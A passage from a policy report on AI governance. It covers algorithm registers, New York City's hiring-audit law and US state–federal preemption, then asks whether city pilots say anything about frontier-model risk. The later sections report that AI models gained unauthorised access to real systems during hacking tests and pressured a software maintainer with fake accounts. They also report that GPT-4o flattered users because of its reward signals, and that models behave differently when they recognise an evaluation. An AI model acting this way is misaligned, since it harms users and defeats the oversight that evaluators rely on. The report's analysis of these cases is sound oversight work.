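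The other attraction is that different governments try different rules. *Subnational Practices in AI Policy* (Klaus and Polsky, 2023) describes how Boston encouraged its staff to experiment with generative AI in the same year that the state of Maine banned it from state business for at least six months. If either choice was a mistake, it affected only one government, and others can compare the results.

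Some local rules are taken up by states, but in a different form. After the city council of Portland, Maine, banned its police from using facial surveillance, the state's House of Representatives voted for a statewide rule with conditions instead of a ban. Police could use the technology to investigate serious crimes if they had probable cause, and could search only certain government databases. Those conditions may suit a state better, but Portland's experience of a ban is poor evidence of how well they work.

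Marcucci and colleagues end with ten lessons for national policymakers and others. Several are hard to disagree with, such as setting out clear principles and teaching the public about AI. The more specific ones are to make some principles legally binding, create new ways of overseeing public systems, and use purchasing rules to influence what suppliers offer. All ten come from what cities adopted, and few of the examples include any measure of the results, so a minister should treat them as options to test. Marcucci and colleagues accept that local governance can be bad, citing Sidewalk Labs in Toronto, and that cities need national policy for a common direction.

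Klaus and Polsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, drew on workshops with city, state and regional officials in the United States and Europe. They found that these officials looked to national and international frameworks for guidance but did not yet influence them. Barcelona, for example, took its risk levels from the draft of the EU's AI Act. Cities had mostly a consultative role in that law, which leaves enforcement to national governments.

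That finding dates from December 2023 and now looks too strong for American states, since a federal bill introduced in 2026 addresses many of the same issues as a California law. It still seems roughly right for cities. Klaus and Polsky add that most local efforts concern governments' own use of AI, which leaves out most of what companies do with it.

### Registers: from two cities to a continent

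Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the best-known public registers of algorithms in 2020. Their entries resemble those Barcelona planned and also explain how staff use each system's results. National governments and the EU have since adopted the idea.

| Register | Who is expected to enter systems | What is known about coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2022 | Public bodies at every level | 1,421 entries in April 2026, with large gaps |
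| United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, 2021 | Central government departments, under a policy that made it mandatory in 2024 | A few dozen records in early 2025 |
| EU database under the AI Act | Companies that provide high-risk systems, and public authorities that use them | Entries on policing and migration will be closed to the public |

The Dutch register is the best test of whether the idea works at national scale, because independent bodies have checked it. The Dutch government (2025) reported in a letter to parliament that the register had grown from 675 to 1,000 entries since the start of that year. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,421 entries in April 2026 and 513 participating organisations by June.

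These figures show that the register is growing, but not what share of algorithms it covers. The Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for transparency, estimated that after two years public bodies had published only 2% of the algorithms with a significant impact. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems. They listed 433, of which 5% were in the register. The 2% figure relies on a guess at the total, and the 5% figure leaves out any systems the organisations didn't mention. The number of entries has roughly doubled since then, but if the total has stayed the same, the Foundation's estimate would rise only to about 4%.

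Part of the problem is that organisations judge their own systems. The Court of Audit concluded that they have an incentive to classify a system as low risk, presumably because a high rating brings more work. They had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half their systems. Registering systems also takes up the time of IT staff, who are scarce in many agencies. In November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority reported that the national tax service had examined only three of 100 algorithms (Drimble, *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht*, 2026). The service cannot tell the public about the risks of algorithms it has not examined.

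Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* reports that most Dutch municipalities publish no risk algorithms, while large cities that already had their own registers, such as Amsterdam and Utrecht, lead in filling the national one. This is another, milder case of site selection. Amsterdam chose to have a register and had people who wanted to run it, but a national scheme has to include councils with neither advantage.

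The childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, did much to create the demand for an algorithm register. Yet the benefits agency, which the public has most reason to watch, was among the slowest to register its algorithms. In a planning letter, the Dutch government scheduled the tax and customs services' algorithms for registration in 2025 and the benefits agency's for 2026.

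In August 2025 the cabinet conceded that progress was insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisicos Nederland* (2025). Members of parliament have asked whether registration should become a legal duty. Andries Kok, a director of the Dutch association of municipalities, opposes a duty and points to gradual progress. A duty would probably bring in more entries, because it gives reluctant managers a reason to act, but it would do less for the quality of those entries unless somebody also checks them.

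Even a complete register contains only what organisations write about themselves. Amsterdam claimed in its entry for Smart Check, its welfare model, that the model treated people more equally than staff did, but the live pilot did not confirm this. None of the counts measures whether residents read the entries or whether an entry ever led an agency to fix or drop a system. A minister who adopts a Dutch-style register can expect a useful list that fills slowly, but should not rely on it to catch bad software.

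The EU database will face the same difficulties in 27 countries. Monterie (2026) reports in *AP waarschuwt* that from December 2027 some organisations must complete a test before they use a high-risk system. The duty to register such systems is in the same part of the AI Act, so the database will probably hold few of them before then.

### New York City's bias audits

Registers mostly cover governments, but New York City took on the harder task of regulating private employers with Local Law 144. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring and promotion software when the law took effect in July 2023.

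An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it is using the tool. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is the software's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group with the highest rate. If the software selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

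*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on a low ratio. A candidate could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, and the published ratio might help their case, so Local Law 144 relies on embarrassment and the fear of lawsuits.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's result alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. A company that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight can conclude that it doesn't have to publish anything.

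Few employers have published audit reports. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports on a wider search, which took hundreds of hours and had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. The companies with reports included about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to manage applications. These numbers do not prove that employers are breaking the law, since many may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that it does not apply to them. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty, because nobody outside a company that publishes nothing can tell whether it is breaking the law.

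Among 386 impact ratios in the 13 different reports that the students found, 96% were above 0.8. The published audits behind these reassuring results may be a favourable selection, like the nudge studies in academic journals, because a company with a bad result has an obvious reason to stop using the tool or to decide that it was never covered.

Missing data can also hide a problem, because many applicants do not state their sex or race and the auditor leaves them out of the ratio. In this invented example, the auditor sees only the first row.

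| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated their sex | 90 of 300 (30%) | 81 of 300 (27%) | 0.90 |
| Did not state it | 70 of 200 (35%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.43 |
| Everyone | 160 of 500 (32%) | 111 of 500 (22%) | 0.69 |

The company would publish 0.90, but the true figure is 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much missing data could change the results of the real audits, and found that many tools that appeared to pass could fall below 0.8. When software gives scores instead of selecting people, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could interview two groups at very different rates without affecting that comparison.

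### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies across the state, called the first two years of enforcement ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints and received very few. One reason may be that the city's complaint line misdirected callers, as it did with 75% of the auditors' test calls. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

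The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. Some of these may turn out to be harmless, but a few disputed cases would not explain so large a difference. The department had not used its own procedures for checking audits or asked the city's technology office for help.

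According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had kept it to a complaint-based system. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations before anyone complains or to study why so few people do. Timko and Schmidt, who work in consulting, and the law firm DLA Piper expect stricter enforcement, but both firms sell services to employers worried about it. The department's refusal to search for violations is a reason to expect weaker enforcement than they predict.

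New York City has had similar trouble with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that a later state audit raised concerns about the city relying on its agencies to declare their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual list had a record number of entries. Like the Dutch totals, that number doesn't show whether agencies left any tools out.

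A national government could write a better version of Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the regulator, which would publish all audits in one place, in a standard format, and keep older versions. They also recommend that employers register an audit before using the tool, and that auditors report how missing data affects the results. Most of these changes would make violations easier to see, but they would not provide the staff to act on them.

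### Copying a rule and learning from it

A government is copying if it adopts a rule because another government has it, and learning if evidence of the rule's effects leads it to adopt, change or reject the rule. The two can look alike from the outside because a rule can spread either way. The number of governments with a register or an audit law therefore measures how popular the idea is, not whether it works.

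Dates help show whether other governments copied a city's law or learned from its results. New York's council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and researchers published the first counts of posted audits in 2024. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the *Null Compliance* study, notes that lawmakers in Europe, Washington and the state capitals were already debating similar measures. Colorado and Illinois passed laws on AI in hiring in 2024, well before the comptroller's report.

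Neither state copied New York's central requirement, a published audit by an outsider. Illinois banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to tell workers about their use of AI. Colorado required companies that used high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess the effects every year, but let them do the assessment themselves. Lawmakers may have been influenced by the early reports from New York or by employers, or they may have had different aims. The timing rules out only a response to the evidence on enforcement, which did not exist yet.

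Copying a city's rules can be reasonable. If several cities use the same format for a register, residents and researchers can compare entries, and suppliers need to fill in only one form. A government that fears serious harm may also decide not to wait years for an evaluation. It can then learn afterwards by setting a date for an independent review and collecting the data the reviewers will need. New York's experience became useful to other governments largely because auditors from outside the city tested the enforcement themselves.

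### Who should make the rules in the United States?

American cities and states have gone further than most in regulating companies that use or build AI, and the federal government has spent a year trying to restrain state and local rules. The dispute is partly about whether local experiments are worth having.

Supporters of state laws often quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state may serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Local Law 144 fits this description quite well, since its weaknesses became clear within two years with little harm to anyone outside New York. The argument is weaker when nobody measures the results, or when a state repeals a law before it has produced any. Colorado postponed its 2024 act and then, in May 2026, replaced it before it had taken effect with a law based mainly on notices. Elon Musk's company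 xAI and the Justice Department had sued, but no court had ruled. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that the new version dropped many of the safety and testing requirements. No company ever had to meet those requirements, so it is unknown whether they would have reduced discrimination.

Another argument is that one large state can set the rule for everyone. Companies often find it cheaper to meet the strictest standard everywhere than to make a separate product for each market, which political scientists call the California effect. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so it cannot easily manage those risks in California alone.

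Supporters see the California effect, in which companies follow a California rule everywhere, as a way to protect people while Congress does nothing. Opponents reply that it lets Californians legislate for voters in 49 other states, and that companies would face a patchwork if several large states did the same. Both arguments have some force. But a strong California effect would undermine the case for letting states experiment, because researchers could not compare states with and without such a rule. SB 53 also limits local experiments by barring California's cities and counties from adding rules on the same subject.

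A third position is to divide authority by subject. Congress would set rules for building the most capable models, which are used nationwide, and states would keep control over how employers, schools, police and others use AI. This division follows where the effects are felt. If New York's audit rule puts off employers, the harm falls mainly on New York, but a badly made frontier model can cause harm anywhere. Some cases would still be hard to assign, such as a company that both develops a model and offers it directly to the public. The division also doesn't settle whether frontier models need different rules at all.

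### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

No federal attempt to override state AI laws has become a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main steps.

| Date | Federal step | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and denies some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones |
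| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Asks Congress for a single national standard that places few burdens on companies |
| July 2026 | Proposed policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission | Argues that a law like Colorado's is invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation; the commission asked for comments |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives | Would regulate developers of frontier models and limit state laws on the same subjects |
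| November 2026 | Outline of a revised bill | Would let states keep rules that are more protective than the federal ones |

EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to set aside state law. This argument has some support in the constitutional rule that federal law overrides state law when it is made by Congress or by an agency acting within powers Congress gave it. But lawsuits and lost funding can influence even a state that would win in court, and Colorado rewrote its act while two suits were pending.

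The bill has moved towards dividing authority by subject. A June draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) explains that the draft left most deployers outside its direct scope. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

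The version that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July has Democratic support, including from Lori Trahan. It would require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States could not add new substantive duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but they would keep their general laws, protections for minors, purchasing rules and rules for deployers and users. Local Law 144 would probably survive because it applies to employers. SB 53's survival is less certain because it covers two of the three restricted subjects, and would depend largely on whether "new" duties include those already in force.

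Trahan's outline of 19 November would replace that limit with a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. However, a state law can be stricter than the federal one in some ways and looser in others. For example, a state might require incident reports within a day but no audits, while the federal law allows two weeks for reports and requires an audit. Somebody would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

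Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible. For now, California's law applies, and a foreign minister looking to the United States for a model will find many rules in force but very little evidence about their effects.

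### Which parts of a rule travel

Standard forms, such as registers, carry over best. The Netherlands turned a city's register into a national one within two years, and more than 500 organisations have joined. Purchasing terms also carry over well, as when Barcelona based its contract clauses on Amsterdam's. A public buyer can enforce them without a new inspectorate by refusing a bid or withholding payment. But it needs enough bargaining power to make a large supplier accept the terms, so small councils may have to buy together, as Klaus and Polsky suggest.

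Duties to disclose carry over nearly as well. New York City and Illinois both require notices to workers, and Colorado kept its notices when it gave up much of the rest of its law. But these duties may spread easily because they require little of anyone. *Null Compliance* concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits in New York, so a duty that is easy to copy may also be weak.

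Rules that require judgment depend on the people who apply them. Somebody has to decide whether a system is high risk, whether an auditor's sample is good enough and whether a company's silence is lawful. In the Netherlands and New York, organisations decided for themselves whether their systems were high risk, and officials rarely checked. A law can partly address this, for instance by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software, even if it believes it is exempt. A regulator could then investigate a random sample of the claimed exemptions.

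The minister can estimate the budget that work needs before copying the rule. If 10,000 employers file an audit each year and a competent check takes two days, the regulator needs about 90 full-time reviewers. If it can afford only nine, it can check one audit in ten, chosen at random, and should say so publicly.

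## Check whether a frontier model is the same kind of thing

People also cite city projects in arguments about the most capable models. An opponent of a new safety law may say that council assistants have handled thousands of requests without serious harm. A campaigner may cite Amsterdam's welfare model as a reason to slow down frontier companies. Both assume that a narrow service and a general-purpose model are the same kind of thing, and people who study AI risk disagree about whether they are.

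### Where the danger lies

Many safety researchers think the danger lies in what a model can do, either by itself or for anyone who gets hold of it. A model that can break into a power company's network has that ability whether or not a city uses it to sort complaints. Governments therefore test abilities directly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on research on more than 30 frontier systems, covering cyber attacks, chemistry and biology among other subjects. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute had a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack two practice networks. The model completed one network in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. A council assistant built on the same model would look harmless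 in a pilot, because residents would ask it about everyday services such as bin collection.

Harm can also come before any customer uses a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August assessment of its own models, treats catastrophic harm as less likely from customers' use than from use inside the company. If that is right, a council, as a customer, sees only the less dangerous kind of use.

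In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) take the opposite view. The two Princeton computer scientists compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal". They mean this as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products companies build with it and from the slower process of people adopting those products and adapting to them.

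On this account, harm arises in use and spreads slowly. Software that reads X-rays hurts no patient until a hospital relies on it, and hospitals take years to do so. Meanwhile, doctors, insurers and courts can learn from small accidents before large ones happen. It is often impossible to tell from the model alone whether a use is harmful. A polite email asking for payment of an invoice may come from a plumber or a fraudster, and the bank is better placed to tell which. Narayanan says in his slides that evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful, and the same reasoning applies to whether it is dangerous. Evidence from deployment would then be the most relevant evidence, and the people who write frontier rules could learn a good deal from Auckland or Barcelona.

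The argument has limited consequences for law. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor object to safety laws they see as overly aggressive, such as the frontier AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. They think preparations made now for superintelligence would turn out to be aimed at the wrong target. They do not object to laws on the harms of present systems and the stronger versions that will soon follow.

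### The replies of 2026

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats "is AI normal?" as the question underlying most other disagreements about AI. In a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that AI may differ greatly from earlier technologies, so work on governance and alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend) is urgent. The reply also makes a weaker argument, that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor have published a guide to their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, comparing it with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. They are expanding the thesis into a book due in 2027.

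Events in the summer of 2026 were a more serious challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. AISI (2026) disclosed a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project during a test and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. These incidents happened without any hospital, council or bank adopting the models, so slow adoption gave no protection.

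The incidents probably required both the misconfigured test and the model's own failure to respect limits. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters could fairly answer that a misconfigured test is an ordinary engineering accident, usually fixed by better containment. Anthropic once said something similar. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. But ordinary software left connected to the internet by mistake does not invent people to lobby a stranger. AISI has since tightened its containment, and it is also studying how the model's failure to respect limits contributed.

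Those who focus on capability also have a weakness, because some of the dangers they fear are very hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. A minister who dismisses deployment evidence as irrelevant may have to rely mostly on expert judgement about this kind of danger.

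The disagreement shrinks when people specify which harm they mean. Wrong benefit decisions and biased hiring happen when an organisation uses the model to help make those decisions, and cities have watched organisations do that. But a person needs only access to the model to get its help with a cyber attack or a weapon, and a city's record provides almost no evidence about that risk. For any proposed frontier rule, the minister can therefore ask whether the harm would still occur if no public agency or company had adopted the model. Some harms can occur without an adopting organisation or a malicious user, as a case from April 2025 shows.

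### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update was meant to make the model's personality more intuitive, and by Friday everyone had it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what would please them. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model went beyond flattery and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

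The cause lay in the last stage of training. In this stage, software scores the model's replies against several "reward signals", such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the model learns to produce more of the replies that score well. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that people's ratings tend to favour agreeable replies.

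Before release the update went through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on stored test questions | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testers talking to the model | Whether it felt helpful and respectful | Some said that it felt slightly off; others worried about its tone and style |
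| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | They were not designed to find flattery of ordinary users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two replies, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers there were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned that work into a test that an update had to pass. Some expert testers were uneasy about the update despite its good scores. OpenAI launched it because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

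The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week. OpenAI's two accounts don't include an estimate of how many people acted on bad advice in that time.

A bigger trial would not have helped. The behaviour was not rare and did not depend on wide use, so a few thousand users were enough to produce it. But the trial mostly recorded whether people liked the replies, and the model's fault was that it had become too good at giving replies people like, which a measure of approval counts as an improvement. Auckland's ease-of-use score has a milder version of this weakness, because residents can find a tool easy to use and still get wrong answers from it.

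The first of the two accounts, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not allow for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI also says it was slow to see how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Even a good test designed around the earlier uses would have been out of date.

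OpenAI promised several changes:

- Tests for sycophancy became part of the process for approving an update.
- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trial looks good.
- Some updates will go first to users who volunteer to try them and comment.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

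The second change is the most valuable because it addresses the decision that went wrong. The volunteer stage is weaker because people who sign up to test a chatbot are likely to be enthusiasts, and probably don't include people in distress who rely on it for advice. All four changes are also promises a company makes about its own procedures, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it keeps them.

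This case offers support to both sides of the dispute. It fits the normal-technology view in that the harm depended on what people used the product for, and deployment revealed it when laboratory tests had not. The speed of the change is harder to reconcile with that view. ChatGPT had taken more than two years to reach 500 million weekly users, but the change reached them in two days. Slow adoption protects society when an organisation first takes up a technology, but once people depend on a product, its supplier can change it for everyone at once.

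### Pilot results expire

OpenAI also says in its account that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, about one every ten weeks. If a pilot takes six months, its evaluation three and the national purchase another six, a model updated at that rate would have about six major updates between the start of the pilot and the start of the service, all under the same name.

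Even experts can disagree about a model because they are looking at different versions with the same name. Epoch AI, a research group, found that this had happened in a disagreement over how good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking. An early version from inside Anthropic was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while a much stronger version from April went to the selected organisations that had access. The people who thought the model unremarkable were right about the version they had seen. A pilot report that names only "GPT" or "Claude" doesn't identify the version either, so the minister should ask for the exact version and the dates.

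An assistant can change even when its model stays the same. OpenAI reduced the sycophancy on Sunday night without changing the model, by rewriting the instructions it receives before every conversation. A council's assistant also depends on such instructions, on the web pages it searches and on any filter that blocks certain questions. A change to any of these can make an old accuracy figure wrong.

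Pilot results can also go out of date because a system improves, as GOV.UK Chat's accuracy did. It makes sense to keep the pilot's test questions and put them to every new version. With 300 questions, a fall from 90% to 80% would show up clearly, although a fall to 87% could easily be mistaken for chance. Rerunning old tests wouldn't have caught the problem with GPT-4o, because the scores would have been as good as before. An agency therefore also needs a few experienced staff who talk to each new version without a script, and someone with the authority to delay a change because of what they report.

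Business customers can often buy access to a fixed version, which delays the problem. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, and an agency that has stayed on one for two years will then face a large change all at once.

### Models that recognise a test

A pilot result may also mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Monitoring the model more closely in use may not make up for this, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

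It does no harm for a model to recognise a test if it then behaves as it would have anyway. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance and points out that Anthropic asks for it in its published constitution for Claude. Nobody outside the company can tell how close the model comes to it. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the company gave little or no indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much, and its wording leaves even the 43% figure unclear.

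An invented example shows why the missing number is the important one. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test in nine of ten evaluation tasks, evaluators will measure a rate of 1.4%, but the rate in ordinary use, where it seldom suspects a test, will be close to 5%. If both rates were 1%, suspecting a test would make no difference. Evaluators cannot distinguish these cases just by knowing how often the model suspects a test.

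Live local pilots have an advantage here because residents make real requests, such as sending a photo of a dumped sofa, which give the model little reason to suspect a test. A government could compare the model's behaviour in records of these conversations with its behaviour in formal tests of the same tasks, and a large gap would be a reason to doubt the tests. But the comparison would cover only what residents ask for, so it would not show how the model behaves when it has the chance to do something seriously dangerous. Laboratories have to stage those situations because nobody should wait for real ones.

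The opposite confusion occurred in the incidents during Anthropic's hacking tests, where the setup described a simulation but the targets were real. So a model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real is also unsafe.

### Safe because it cannot, or safe because it will not

A system can have a good safety record because it seldom attempts anything harmful or because its attempts fail. For example, an agent might attempt something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000 and succeed in one attempt out of 1,000. It would then cause serious harm once in 10 million tasks, which looks excellent. If the next model attempts harm just as often but is more capable, so that one attempt in ten succeeds, it would cause serious harm once in 100,000 tasks, a hundred times as often. The first model's record would not have shown this risk unless somebody had counted the failed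 attempts.

METR, a non-profit group that evaluates frontier models, has applied this distinction to a real company. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Mowshowitz sums up the review as questioning the report's methods but agreeing that the risk is low.

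Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though they state that Anthropic removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. A more thorough review might have found the safeguards stronger or weaker than they appeared on paper.

If the risk is low mainly because the models' capability is limited, that reason is weakening. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, and that its best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning the models now score too well for the tests to measure further progress. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the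 model's abilities. With some additional information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

METR examined that last danger more closely in November, with access to a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data. If models can do the research that produces better models, progress could become too fast for anyone to check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic's own report says that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow.

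None of this proves that the next model will be dangerous, since safeguards can improve along with capability, but it does mean that a frontier safety record should come with a date and an explanation of why it is clean. A minister who concludes that a law can wait because existing models have caused no catastrophe is relying on the limits of models that developers are working hard to improve. A city's record is even less direct evidence about future models, because the narrow service has kept the model from attempting most tasks.

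### Switching it off

Amsterdam ended its welfare pilot by sending applications back to caseworkers, and OpenAI withdrew its update by returning users to the earlier model. Both could do so because they controlled their systems and the old arrangements still existed. An agency that has closed its phone line and let the staff go can still switch off its assistant, but it no longer has the old service to return people to.

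Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make the model work. Anyone can download a copy and run it without the developer. If it turns out a month later that the model gives good instructions for making a dangerous virus, the developer can delete the original files, but the copies will remain. People with a copy can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, and they won't get the developer's corrections unless they choose to install them. Theft of the weights would have the same result, which is why Anthropic's report lists protecting them as a safeguard.

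Publication also has advantages for councils. Researchers can examine an open model closely, and work on such models produced several of the methods for forecasting rare behaviour. An agency that runs its own copy also controls when it changes, so its pilot results stay valid for longer. But the agency has to find and install its own fixes, which many councils would struggle to do.

If a service can go back to its old system, the minister may accept some uncertainty, extend the service region by region and stop if something goes wrong. The release of a model's weights cannot be reversed, so evidence about the worst uses has to exist beforehand. That evidence has to come from tests of what the model can do when somebody tries to misuse it, including after removing its refusals, and a city can contribute very little to those tests. A city's experience is still useful for a hosted model, which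 the supplier can withdraw, although withdrawal does not undo the advice people have already followed.

### What cities can still teach the frontier

San Francisco learned how many Waymo cars had stopped, and how long dispatchers had spent on hold, by comparing the company's figures with its own emergency services' records. An outside party helps with incident reporting at the frontier in the same way. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests, and reported three. It had missed a batch of transcripts, and found a fourth case in August while preparing records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

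Without METR's request, the company might not have found the fourth case for some time. That is a good argument for requiring taxi companies, welfare agencies and frontier developers alike to hand records to an outside body after an incident. The reviewer should also differ from the system under review, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes, and here Claude searched Claude's own records.

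Purchasing terms carry over for a different reason, because a government deals with the same few suppliers whatever it buys. Because OpenAI expected its April update to be subtle, it did not announce the change, so a contract requiring notice of "major" changes would not have helped a customer. Better terms would name the exact version, require notice of every change to the model or its standing instructions, and give the agency the right to stay on the old version while it reruns its tests. They could also require the supplier to report serious incidents involving the same model elsewhere. These terms protect people who use the agency's service, but they don't address criminals with private accounts or how a developer uses a model internally.

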